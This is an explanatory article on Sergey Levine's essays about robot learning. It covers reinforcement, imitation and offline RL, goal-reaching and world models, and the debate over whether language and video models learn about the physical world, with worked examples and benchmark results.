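# Sergey Levine's essays on learning, action and language models

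## What did Levine write, and what does a reader need to know first?

Sergey Levine's essays on learning and action are five short pieces about how a machine could come to understand the physical world. Levine published them between 2021 and 2025, first a conference paper and then four posts on the blog *Learning and Control*. Levine, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, works on machine learning for decision making and control, mostly with robots. Imbue's 2023 podcast interview *Sergey Levine, UC Berkeley* counts Levine among the pioneers of modern deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trying things and finding out how well they went.

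Levine also has a commercial interest in robot learning. He co-founded Physical Intelligence, a company that began in 2024 and builds general-purpose models for controlling robots. On 13 October, the company announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that it was opening its latest models to outside developers, who can adapt them with their own data and run them on their own robots. Two weeks later, it was in talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year, and had no revenue yet, according to Dina (2026), who relays a Bloomberg report in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*.

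The company has no sales, so its valuation depends on what investors believe about the future of robot learning, and the 2025 essays bear on that belief. One reader of the last essay supposed in the comments that it was aimed at venture capitalists. Levine replied that quite a few readers had found the essay obvious, about half of them obviously right and the other half obviously wrong. The financial interest is relevant, but it can't account for the whole line of thought. More than two years before the company existed, Levine (2021) was already complaining in *Understanding the World Through Action* that training in simulation gives a learner few opportunities to find out how the real world works.

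### The five pieces

In order, with the question behind each:

- *Understanding the World Through Action*, six pages in the Blue Sky track (for speculative ideas) of the Conference on Robot Learning, November 2021. What should a machine train on if nobody labels its data or sets its tasks?
- *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, a post from about the start of 2023, since Levine calls ChatGPT "recently released" in it. Could a model that predicts what people will type help a system to pursue a goal in conversation?
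- *The Promise of Generalist Robotic Policies*, early 2024. Can one system, trained on data from many robots and tasks, take over from a specialist for each?
- *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, June 2025. Why have language models acquired so many human abilities when models that learn from video have not?
- *Sporks of AGI*, July 2025 (a spork is a spoon and fork in one, and AGI is artificial general intelligence). Can cheap substitutes, such as simulation or videos of people, replace a robot's own experience?

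In April 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter's page on the blog, *Learning and Control*, listed the four posts and nothing newer. Levine's more recent remarks come from interviews, including The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, which covers humanoid robots, Chinese robotics and how deployment might happen.

All five essays are position pieces, and Levine reports no new experiments in them. The nearest exception is the 2023 post, in which Levine describes tests of a method for training dialogue systems, but those tests come from a separate paper Levine co-authored, *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022). A reader therefore has to judge the essays by their reasoning and by evidence from elsewhere.

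### Ways to train a robot to put a cup in a sink

Many times a second, a robot learning to put a cup in a sink registers its *state* s, which consists of camera images and the angles of its joints. It then issues a small motor command, the *action* a. The *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it until the robot reliably puts the cup in the sink. Training methods differ in what determines those adjustments.

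In *reinforcement learning* (RL) they come from a *reward*, a number that tells the learner how good an outcome was. An engineer might set it at 1 when the robot releases the cup into the sink and 0 at every other moment. The robot tries actions, at first more or less at random, and the algorithm makes the ones that led to reward more likely. The awkward part is that the reward arrives at the end, while the move that made the difference may have come much earlier. Many algorithms deal with this by learning a value function Q(s, a), the total reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on:

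Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in that state. The discount γ is slightly below 1, which makes early rewards count for more than late ones. If an action can have different outcomes, the right-hand side is an average over them. Suppose γ is 0.9. With the cup above the sink, opening the gripper earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. One step earlier, carrying the cup to the sink earns no immediate reward but leads to a state worth 1, so its value is 0.9. Gripping the cup on the counter, a step before that, is worth 0.81. Knocking it to the floor is worth 0. The reward at the sink therefore determines the values of the earlier actions, and the robot only has to pick the action with the highest value at each step.

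*Imitation learning* doesn't use a reward. An operator performs the task many times by controlling the robot's arm, and the system records each state with the action the operator chose. Training then raises the probability of those actions by minimising the average of −log π(a|s) over the recordings. The policy can learn the operator's mistakes as well as their skill. The formula also has no term for what happens at the sink, so a policy that matches every movement except that it lets go of the cup two centimetres too soon gets a nearly perfect score.

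*Offline RL* still uses a reward, but it learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, good and bad, instead of running new trials. In a keynote talk, Levine (2022) presented it as the answer to one of the biggest problems of modern RL, its poor use of the large and varied datasets that had made other machine learning succeed.

Two recordings illustrate the gain over imitation. In the first, the robot grips the cup properly but drops it on the way, for a reward of 0. In the second, somebody has already put the cup in the gripper, and the robot carries it to the sink and lets go, for a reward of 1. If the robot copies both recordings, it copies the drop, and if it copies only the successful one, it never learns to grip. But the value function learns from the second recording that carrying a held cup is worth 0.9. Gripping leads to a held cup, so it is worth 0.81, even though the only attempt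 that included it failed. The resulting policy grips, carries and releases, a sequence that appears in neither recording. Levine makes the same point in the 2023 post, using the example of technical-support staff who are each good at a different part of the job.

This works only if the network represents the held cup in both recordings as the same kind of situation. A deeper difficulty, which Levine puts first among the challenges of offline RL, is that the algorithm has to estimate counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Suppose no recording shows a robot throwing the cup across the kitchen. The value function still assigns a number to throwing, but that number is a guess. If it is too high, the maximum in the formula will select it, and without new trials the algorithm won't get the data on broken cups that would correct the mistake.

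*Self-supervised learning* trains a network to predict a hidden part of the data, without reward or demonstrations. For example, the network might receive a second of kitchen video and predict the next frame. The video already contains that frame, so nobody has to label anything. If the network also receives the robot's action and must predict the resulting state, it is learning a *dynamics model*, s′ = f(s, a). This model is useful but isn't yet a policy, because a network that can predict where a falling cup will land still needs something else to choose the actions that land it in the sink.

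*Next-token prediction*, the basic training of language models, is self-supervised learning on text. Given "she rinsed the cup and put it in the", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training raises the probability of the token the writer actually used by minimising −log p(next token | text so far). If the text so far is treated as the state and the next token as the action, this is the formula for imitation learning. The training is self-supervised because the correct answers come from the text itself, and it is also imitation because those answers are things people did. Much of Levine's later argument about language models depends on describing the training as imitation.

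The methods also place very different demands on people:

| Method | Data it needs | Who must supply the data |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The robot's own attempts, each with a reward | The robot makes the attempts; an engineer defines the reward, and somebody puts the cup back each time |
| Imitation learning | Recordings of the task done well, with the action at every moment | Skilled operators, usually by remote control |
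| Offline RL | Stored attempts of any quality, with actions and rewards | Earlier robots and operators; a person or program scores the outcomes |
| Self-supervised learning | Unlabelled images, video or sensor readings | Anyone with a camera; a researcher chooses what the network must predict |
| Next-token prediction | Text | Everyone who has written something, usually for other reasons |

Trial and error is the most independent of these, but the least practical in a home. Levine told Imbue that a robot simply running an RL algorithm in somebody's kitchen would wave its arm about and break the window, then the dishes, then itself. This is one reason so much RL is done in simulation.

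Demonstrations are safer but require human labour. TWIML AI's *π0*, a podcast episode with Levine about Physical Intelligence's first general model, describes human operators collecting such data at teleoperation rigs. The RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, notes that these recordings fit the robot closely, since the operator is moving the actual machine. Human dexterity and speed are hard to capture this way, though, because the operator works at a distance and often can't feel what the gripper touches. People had already written large amounts of text before anyone thought of training a model on it, but there is no comparable stock of motor commands.

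### The bitter lesson

The essays share a premise about why data matter so much. In 2019 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published the short essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over seventy years of AI research, Sutton found that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a program, which did well until a more general method overtook it by using more computation. The lesson is bitter for the researchers whose insight went into the losing program. In chess, for example, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs that tried to encode how good players think.

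The hand-built approach to the cup would be a program that finds the rim, computes a grasp and plans a path over the edge of the sink. The program fails if the cup is transparent, upside down or under a plate, so each of these cases needs a new rule. The general approach would be to train a large network with few built-in assumptions on many recordings of cups.

Levine opens the 2021 paper with this lesson, but gives data as much weight as computation, whereas Sutton had written mainly about computation. Levine argues, in what he concedes may be a caricature, that engineers who build in knowledge build in their own imperfect version of it, and that a model that learns from data will reach more accurate conclusions. He finds a parallel in Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's work on human skill. People who follow rules they can state tend to perform like novices, while experts rely on many exceptions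 and special cases that they can't put into words. If experts can't state what they know, nobody can program it in. Levine's second lesson is that human labelling becomes a bottleneck once models and datasets are large enough. He extends this to self-supervised learning, where a person still has to invent the prediction task.

The bitter lesson is a generalisation from history, and people who accept it draw different conclusions for robots. Readers recognised it in *Sporks of AGI*, and one of them called Levine's argument the bitter lesson "in geometric clothing". Another objected that some built-in constraints, such as symmetries and conservation laws, are features of reality rather than mere human assumptions, and that a learner that ignores them becomes less grounded. The objection is strongest where data are scarce. A robot with a few hundred hours of experience might do better to start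 with some physics, even though a network with unlimited recordings could learn for itself that cups fall.

The disagreement has practical consequences for the use of simulation. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, also holds that robot learning "is falling to The Bitter Lesson", and expects it to follow the path of language models, with imitation learning on a huge scale and then RL in simulators. Levine starts from the same premise but treats a simulator as another human design, with its designers' assumptions built in. Others doubt that the lesson has reached robotics at all. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Will Generative AI Transform Robotics?* covers a debate at a major robotics conference over whether generative AI would make many traditional methods obsolete, and reports a consensus that the technology holds promise but significant challenges remain.

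Sutton's lesson can't settle this, because it favours learning over hand-built knowledge without specifying what to learn from. A robot could learn that cups break by dropping some. It could also copy an operator who is careful with them, watch many kitchen videos, or start from a language model whose training text mentions broken cups thousands of times. Any of these robots might handle a cup gently, but Levine's essays are about whether they would know the same thing, and which of them would cope with a cup unlike any in the data. All five essays are about where a learner's knowledge of the world comes from.

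## Can a machine come to understand the world by learning to act in it?

In *Understanding the World Through Action*, Levine answers yes, provided the machine learns to bring about every outcome it can, and not only the few that somebody has asked for. The argument runs in five steps:

1. Large, general models trained on large and varied data beat models with human knowledge built in (the bitter lesson).
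2. Whatever limits the data therefore limits the model, and human labelling limits the data.
3. The hand-designed prediction tasks of self-supervised learning are a further limit. A popular one in computer vision is to judge whether two altered images came from the same original. Designing tasks that teach something useful takes human insight, which may well be the next bottleneck.
4. A model is useful because somebody bases decisions on its output, and decisions change something in the world.
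5. So training should aim at changing the world directly. A system that learns to bring about any possible outcome will have to find out how the world works.

The step about hand-designed tasks is the weakest. Levine counts next-token prediction as one of these tasks, yet it has produced large advances in language models since 2021. Goal-reaching takes some design too, since somebody has to decide what counts as a goal and how close is close enough. Levine partly concedes this, but replies that the reward can be derived from a well-defined question, such as which action is most likely to lead to a given outcome.

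Nobody needs a robot that can produce "any possible outcome", either. Crumbs on a kitchen counter can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and a robot that practised them all would never have time to learn to handle the cups. Levine asks for control of the world "in meaningful ways" and admits that "meaningful" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

### Practice in the kitchen and practice in memory

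Levine imagines a household robot that pursues whatever goal its user sets. In its spare time, it thinks of outcomes it might be able to bring about and practises them, and each session is supposed to improve its understanding of cause and effect. Levine expects readers to find this far-fetched for a commercial product, and the examples of a broken window and dishes in the later Imbue interview show why.

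Offline RL gets around the problem. An offline algorithm is "comparatively indifferent" to where its experience came from, so a robot that only does chores could still play, though "only virtually, in its 'memories'", by training on recordings of its chores and treating any outcome as the goal.

Relabelling lets a robot learn from a failed attempt by changing the goal to match what it did. Suppose the robot was supposed to put a cup in the sink but left it on the draining board. The recording earns a reward of 0 for the original goal. If the training program changes the goal to "cup on the draining board", the same movements count as a success. Pong, Gu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Temporal Difference Models* that every recorded step can be reused for many different goals without collecting new data. Levine would extend the method to anything with well-defined actions, including recommender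 systems, stock management and dialogue.

### From reaching goals to predicting what happens

The system at the centre of this proposal is a goal-conditioned policy, π(a|s,g), an ordinary policy with the goal g as an extra input. Its value function takes the same extra input. If arriving at g earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns anything, then

Q(s, a, g) = P(s′ = g | s, a) + γ · E[max Q(s′, a′, g)]

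The first term is the probability of reaching g on this move. The second is the average value of continuing from the next state s′, with cases where the robot has already reached g counted as zero.

When γ = 0, the second term is zero and Q(s, a, g) is the probability that the next state is g. Computing Q for every possible g gives the probability of each outcome of an action, which is a dynamics model. In a corridor of four states, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, moving right from state 1 leads to state 2, so Q(1, right, 2) = 1 and Q(1, right, 4) = 0. If one move in five failed and left the agent in place, Q(1, right, 2) would be 0.8 and Q(1, right, 1) would be 0.2.

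Now let γ be 0.9, with a dry floor and state 4 as the goal:

| State | Value of moving left | Value of moving right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 |

The values for moving right shrink by the discount with each extra step from the goal, as they did for the cup and the sink. Moving left from state 1 bumps the robot into the wall and leaves it in state 1 with a move wasted, so the value is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The robot can tell that it should go right by comparing 0.81 with 0.729. With a one-step model, it would have to chain three predictions to discover that state 4 was reachable.

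Pong and colleagues, including Levine, derived the γ = 0 case for a slightly different reward, the negative of the distance between the next state and the goal. They added that the connection by itself is "not very useful", because a one-step model doesn't help with distant goals. A larger γ does help, but it introduces a different source of error, which *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) analyzes for a related kind of model. To cover 95% of the future that matters at a discount of 0.99, a one-step model must make 299 predictions in a row, each based on the last, and its errors accumulate. A model trained with a larger γ needs fewer predictions, but it is trained partly on its own predictions, so errors accumulate during training instead.

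### The limits Levine admits

Some tasks have no final state to reach. Suppose the corridor gives a reward of 1 for every crossing from state 2 to state 3, and the episode never ends. The best behaviour is to move back and forth between the two states forever, but a robot with state 3 as its goal crosses once and stops. Somebody could keep it moving by alternating its goals, but then that person, rather than the robot, has solved the task. Levine accepts that there may be no single outcome that maximises an arbitrary reward. He hopes that a goal-reaching policy will have learned enough to adapt quickly, and leaves the question of whether a more universal objective exists for future work.

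Besides the counterfactual problem of the thrown cup, offline RL is unstable. Small changes to an algorithm's settings can ruin the result, and an offline learner can't run trials to find out which settings work. In supervised learning, engineers count a model's mistakes on labelled examples held back from training (a validation set). Levine notes that offline RL has no equivalent, because held-back recordings only contain the results of actions that somebody took, and the new policy will take different ones. The sure way to score the policy is to run it on the robot, which offline training is supposed to avoid.

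### A theorem about capable agents

In 2021 the claim that a goal-reaching agent must understand its world rested on an intuition and on the γ = 0 case. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something close to it. Their theorem is about worlds with finitely many states and fixed rules, in which every state is reachable from every other and the agent sees everything. A goal can be a sequence, such as reaching state 3 and then state 1, or a choice between sequences. The agent must handle all goals of up to n sub-goals, with a success rate at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then estimate the probability P of any transition, with an error of at most

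√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If a transition has even odds and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51. An agent that succeeds only half as often as it could must handle n = 101 for the same guarantee.

The proof uses the agent's bets to estimate how likely a step is to succeed. On the slippery corridor, an experimenter could offer the agent two ways to reach its goal. It can move left first and then succeed in at most k of fifty attempts to step from state 2 to state 3, or move right first and succeed in more than k. A competent agent chooses the more likely option, so its first move shows which option that is. The experimenter raises k until the agent switches from right to left. If it switches at around 40, the chance of a successful step is about 0.8. The method doesn't depend on how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

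The sequences matter, because Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at one-step goals without containing a world model. This is consistent with the γ = 0 result, which is about value functions. A value function contains the actual probabilities, while a policy only ranks the actions. A policy that chooses an action with a 0.8 chance of success over one with a 0.1 chance would make the same choice if the chances were 0.3 and 0.2, so its choice doesn't usefully narrow down either probability.

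The theorem supports the claim that competence at many long goals requires knowing how the world works. It gives weaker support to Levine's further claim that this knowledge will be causal. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can be optimal at every goal in its own environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, though it would need to know this to cope with a changed environment. The agent may also know nothing about rare events, since the bound allows large relative errors in small probabilities.

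An agent that first learned a dynamics model and then planned with it would also satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the theorem does not favour goal-reaching as a way to train. Richens and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion to Levine's. They argue that if learning a world model is unavoidable, a main reason for avoiding explicit ones disappears.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, later extended the result to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that choose at random. Agents that choose at random must still learn their environment if their δ is below one half.

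### More layers and more data

If the argument is right, goal-reaching should improve with scale the way language modelling did. The best evidence that it can is *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025). Its simulated robots learned by trying to reach goals, without demonstrations or task rewards. A network learned the value function by matching a state and an action to a state that came later in the same attempt, rather than to states from other attempts. The policy then learned to choose actions that matched the goal.

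Networks in this field usually have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues increased the depth from 4 layers to 64, and to 1,024 in some mazes. Deeper networks increased the time the robot spent near its goal in each episode by 2 to 5 times in manipulation tasks, more than 20 times in long mazes and more than 50 times in humanoid tasks. The gains often came in jumps. With 4 layers the humanoid threw itself towards the goal, with 16 it walked, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall.

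In one of their comparisons, a robot in a maze had to move away from the goal first to get around a wall. The 4-layer network gave high values to places a short straight-line distance from the goal, even when a wall was in between. The 64-layer network's values followed the path through the maze. That network had no map, so it had learned the layout from practice at reaching places.

All of this happened in simulation, though, where robots could try things freely. Wang and colleagues found little benefit from deeper networks when they trained them on fixed recordings. In another test, they trained a deep and a shallow network on experience gathered by a third network. When the third network was shallow, and so had explored poorly, the deep learner did about as badly as the shallow one. This poses a difficulty for the robot that plays in its memories. The algorithm may be able to learn from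 data collected by anyone, but if the robot only does chores, its data will leave out most of what it could do.

Offline goal-reaching can also fail when the data has good coverage. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans, Levine and colleagues (2025) built simulated datasets of up to a billion transitions (a state, an action and the state that followed), a thousand times the usual size. They kept the rest of the problem easy by giving the learner exact positions instead of images and recordings that covered the necessary moves. The tasks were long: rearranging eight cubes, solving two button puzzles and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. None of the four standard methods they tested solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the eight cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the data grew, and using a network with 591 million parameters,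 which took eight days to train, didn't solve the problem.

They blame the length of the tasks. In the corridor, the 0.81 at state 1 is calculated from the 0.9 at state 2, which is calculated from the 1 at state 3. In practice these values are estimates, and an error in one carries over to the one before it. Park and colleagues isolated the effect with a combination lock, a row of up to 4,096 states in which one of two buttons moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. Errors in the learned values grew with distance from the goal, and tuning or enlarging the network helped little. Even a small error can change which move looks better. For a robot at the wall of a corridor with the goal 100 moves away and γ = 0.999, moving right is worth 0.906 and moving left 0.905.

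The remedy is to shorten the chain. Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, proposes several intermediate goals some way ahead, picks the one with the highest value and leaves a second policy to reach it. It was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered all of them, even with a billion transitions. Park and colleagues say their manipulation datasets contain at least as many behaviours as one of the largest robotics datasets, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. In May 2026, *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* still described the same obstacle as the main difficulty.

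### Learning the dynamics directly

If learning to reach goals amounts to learning a kind of dynamics model, a machine could instead learn the model directly. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, is the best-known advocate of this approach. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, describes how a machine would act with such a model. The machine specifies a target state and searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will lead there. The model should predict an abstract summary that omits unpredictable details, rather than pixels, most of which nobody can predict.

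LeCun accepts that machines can learn by acting. He thinks a curious machine should try the actions whose results it is unsure of, like the eight-month-old babies who keep throwing toys off a high chair to see whether they all fall. He and Levine disagree about what to train for. Levine agrees that a dynamics model is probably an effective use of unlabelled data, but objects that its objective is "largely disconnected" from making anything happen. The model is scored on how well it predicts, whether or not the thing predicted matters. LeCun's abstract summary only partly answers this, because it selects for what is predictable. It can keep the kitchen clock, which is perfectly predictable but no use for moving cups, and leave out the moment a wet cup starts to slip, which is very important but hard to predict.

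One advantage of a dynamics model is that it isn't tied to a particular task. A planner could use it to handle the shuttling task by scoring imagined crossings, with no retraining. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, with LeCun as a co-author) compared such a planner with five methods that learn policies without a dynamics model. It used 23 datasets from simple navigation tasks, in which a dot moves between rooms or through a maze. With plentiful good data the planner came last, at 80% success against 86 to 100% for the others. But it needed the least data, and it was the only method that still worked when the maze had a layout that wasn't in the training data. These tasks are much simpler than controlling a robot hand, but the result fits the theory that a model can apply what it has learned about walls to any maze, whereas a policy trained in one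 maze may have learned only its routes.

The strongest recent evidence for explicit models comes from Levine's group. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a dynamics model to predict the result of ten actions at a time, so 100 steps took ten predictions instead of 100. They then trained a value function on the predicted episodes. This method, MAC, succeeded 30% of the time on the eight cubes, compared with 19% for SHARSA, and 99% of the time on one of the button puzzles, compared with 91%. In the giant humanoid maze, MAC scored 0%, while the best method without a dynamics model reached 82%. The group suspects MAC failed there because each time the humanoid's feet touch the ground, its motion changes abruptly in ways that are hard to predict.

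*MAC-v2* (Park and Levine, November 2026) extended the method to camera images. It solved 95% of one set of visual puzzles and 53% of the two-cube tasks, compared with 22% and 13% for the best rival on each, but was slightly behind on single cubes. Each task had its own reward, so the experiments didn't test whether the method could reach arbitrary goals. The network that summarises each image was trained to produce summaries that predict the next summary, predict reward and help reproduce the recorded actions. Park and Levine found that reliable long predictions depended on training the summary for control as well as for prediction. Levine's 2021 objection therefore still counts against a model that only learns to predict, but a dynamics model doesn't have to be trained only to predict.

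## Do language models learn about the world, or copy the people who wrote the text?

Language models begin by training to predict the next token, a task that never rewards them for making anything happen. Yet by 2025, models that began this way could write software, work through mathematics problems and explain why a cup near the edge of a table might fall. These abilities are hard to explain for anyone who doubts that prediction alone can teach a machine much. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, Levine suggests that people had already done the learning and the models copied the results.

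### Shadows of the human mind

The essay starts from an old hope in AI that the mind runs on one learning algorithm. If one procedure accounts for sight, speech and planning, researchers only have to find it and give it data, rather than engineer each ability separately.

In a passage that latentnumber quoted on Hacker News, Levine compares recognising the mind's algorithm to a problem in physics. Many equations could describe a bouncing spring, and physicists take Hooke's law to be the right one because it is simple and predicts well. By the same reasoning, a simple algorithm that reproduces much of what the mind does is probably the one the mind uses. Next-token prediction is very simple, and language models do a good deal of what minds do, so perhaps people also learn by predicting what comes next.

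The results of video prediction are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. A novelist might write only that a cup fell, while a camera records how it tipped, turned and broke. A model that predicts video should therefore learn more about the physical world than one that predicts text, but video prediction had not produced the same results as text prediction.

Levine argues that video records the world, while text records how people understand it after years of seeing and handling things. A model trained on text can therefore pick up some of their mental representations without having to discover how people form them from experience, a shortcut that video doesn't offer. Levine calls this way of learning from text "an incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains".

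In the cave allegory from Plato's *Republic*, prisoners chained to face a wall see only the shadows of objects that people carry past a fire behind them, and they take the shadows for the real things. In berwingan's summary of Levine's version, the human mind casts a shadow on the Internet and the language model reconstructs the mind from that shadow, so a model that reads about a cup is two steps away from the cup.

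The copying explanation does break the inference from simplicity. A photocopier can reproduce all of Shakespeare by a simple process, but that doesn't show that Shakespeare wrote by a simple process. But there are other possible explanations for why video models have failed to match language models, including cost. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners* that the leading models for learning from video are orders of magnitude smaller than language models, partly because training on video is expensive. If cost is the reason, larger video models might catch up.

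### A camera at the window

In September 2025, Levine put the argument slightly differently to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. If a model has to predict everything that a camera pointed out of a window will see, he said, it could learn a great deal about the psychology of pedestrians without getting to the water and ice particles in the clouds, or the reverse. Text, by contrast, has already been reduced to "those bits that we as humans care about".

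The blogger segyges makes a similar point in *some thoughts on the platonic representation*, writing that "text is created, not recorded". Writers leave out most of what is in front of them, whereas most of the pixels in a video are noise or nearly the same as their neighbours.

Language models may learn well from text because text is a good summary of the world, or because it contains human thinking that a model can copy. A weather station's log, for example, is a good summary but contains hardly any thinking. The difference matters for robots because a robot might be able to make its own summaries of the world even if it can't read anyone's thoughts.

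Levine proposes that a robot could use its purpose to summarise what it perceives. People concentrating on a task can fail to see things right in front of them, and Levine takes this as a sign that focus must be very useful. A robot carrying a cup has a reason to attend to the rim and ignore the clouds. In the 2021 idea of learning by reaching goals, the goals would then also determine what the robot needs to perceive.

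Levine uses "copying" to mean more than repetition. He told Patel that a language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which dictionaries use to show how single words sound. Levine is sure that no model's training data included a recipe written that way, so the model must have combined two things it had learned. He also grants that language has produced systems with a deep understanding of the world ("clearly it has").

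That concession looks odd next to the cave, until one notices that "understanding" can mean at least three things:

- *Human-like behaviour*: the system says and does what a person who understood would say and do.
- *An accurate world model*: something inside the system tracks how the world works, so its answers stay right in situations nobody has described.
- *Learning from experience*: the system can find out new things for itself, as a child does by dropping a cup.

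On Levine's argument, language models can have a lot of the first and some of the second, but their success doesn't show that anybody has found the algorithm behind the third.

### Can video models reason now?

Three months after the essay appeared, a Google DeepMind team published the best evidence against its premise. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the video generator Veo 3 a starting image and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. Veo 3 could trace edges, separate objects, complete symmetrical patterns and move a red circle through a maze, though it hadn't been trained for any of these tasks. On five-by-five mazes, it found a legal route within ten tries 78% of the time, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released about half a year earlier.

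A language model may have produced some of these results, because the commercial system uses one to rewrite the user's instruction. Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably supplied the answers to the Sudoku puzzles. The maze result is more secure, because they checked that a language model alone couldn't reliably solve the mazes from the image. Ten tries is generous, though. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) also focused on Veo 3 and judged it "not yet reliable" as a reasoner by itself, with particular trouble in long causal chains and strict geometry.

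*A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), whose authors include Wiedemer, scored models by fixed rules on 100 tasks, such as fetching a key in a maze and taking it to the door of the same colour. People scored 0.974 out of 1, OpenAI's Sora 2 scored 0.546 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.480. Extra training on 200,000 examples of tasks of this kind raised an open model, Wan2.2, from 0.371 to 0.689. With another 300,000 examples, it scored 0.685.

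Most of those tasks use simple drawings, which may put video models at a disadvantage, since they learn mostly from real footage. *VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses realistic images for 27 kinds of task. It multiplies a score for reaching the goal by a score for obeying the rules on the way. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51 out of 100.

The newest and most revealing test is *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, the first picture shows a box a few millimetres short of the point where it would fall off a table, and the second shows it a few millimetres past that point. A model solves a pair only if it gets both outcomes right, so guessing would solve 25% of pairs. The best of 11 video models averaged 18.3% across photographic and simulated scenes. Most of the time, the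 models showed the same outcome for both pictures.

On the photographic pairs (many of them edited photographs or staged synthetic images), Luo and colleagues could compare several ways of predicting:

| System | Pairs solved |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| Best video model | 31.3% |
| The same video model, told what will happen | 86.7% |
| Vision-language model, answering in words | 87.3% |
| Vision-language model that writes code to measure the picture | 93.3% |

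The third row shows that the video model can usually draw the right future once someone specifies it, but can't work out that future from the picture. A language model with a visual input can, so the picture contains enough information. Larger video models and models with special training in physics did little better. This counts against the hope that bigger models will be enough, and it fits Levine's explanation well.

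Predicting video can still teach a model a great deal about how scenes are laid out in space, even if models of this kind are poor at judging which way a box will go. Wang and colleagues took a pretrained video generator and fine-tuned it to estimate depth, outline objects and locate the joints of a body. The fine-tuned model often matched or beat specialist systems, and for depth it needed 7 to 500 times less training data than leading rivals.

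A toy problem separates the two explanations for the advantage of text. In *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube would look like after a series of turns, starting from a solved cube with three of its six faces in view. Some models predicted video, and others predicted a list of the colours on the visible stickers. A video model with a billion parameters got all the visible stickers right in 83.7% of cases over nine turns. A list model with 2.8 million parameters was right 99.86% of the time after twenty turns and used several thousand times less computation.

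Neither dataset contains human thinking for a model to copy. The list leaves out everything except the stickers, and that alone made a large difference. Part of the advantage of text may therefore have nothing to do with scanning minds. Guo and colleagues also found that a lower prediction error didn't guarantee a better grasp of the cube. At one stage of training, the billion-parameter model predicted the video more accurately than a model with 70 million parameters, but it got the stickers right in only 3.67% of frames, compared with 41% for the smaller model. Supplying the sticker colours during training raised a small video model's accuracy from 31.1% to 67.3%. Here a person had to decide that the stickers were what mattered, but Levine hopes that a robot's goals could determine this instead.

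### Does predicting text require a model of the world?

The strongest reply to Levine is that predicting text well requires modelling what the text is about. It helps to know about cups and cats when continuing "she balanced the cup on the cat, and a moment later". The reply is stronger for text that records something other than opinion, such as a tide table. The next figure in the table depends on the moon, so a model that predicts it from the earlier figures has to capture something about tides, regardless of what the typist was thinking. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* describes this view as an emerging theory, whose supporters cite benchmark scores, the similarity of the representations inside different large models, and the old idea that language mirrors the structure of reality.

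The best-known experiments on the question use the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the same type as a language model on lists of moves from games, without giving it the board or the rules. It learned to propose moves that were nearly always legal. The researchers then trained a second, simpler network that could identify which pieces were on which squares from the first network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different board position, the proposed moves changed to suit the new position. The first network was therefore using a representation of the board to choose its moves.

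In the main version of the experiment, a program generated the games by choosing legal moves at random, so the transcripts contained no player's strategy. A network can therefore learn a world model by predicting sequences, even when there is no player's thinking to copy. But Othello is an easy case because it has 64 squares and fixed rules, and the list of moves determines the position exactly. Text about kitchens is incomplete and sometimes false, and it rarely mentions how hard to grip a wet glass. The experiment shows that a network can recover a hidden world from a sequence that fully determines it, but most writing falls far short of determining the world it describes.

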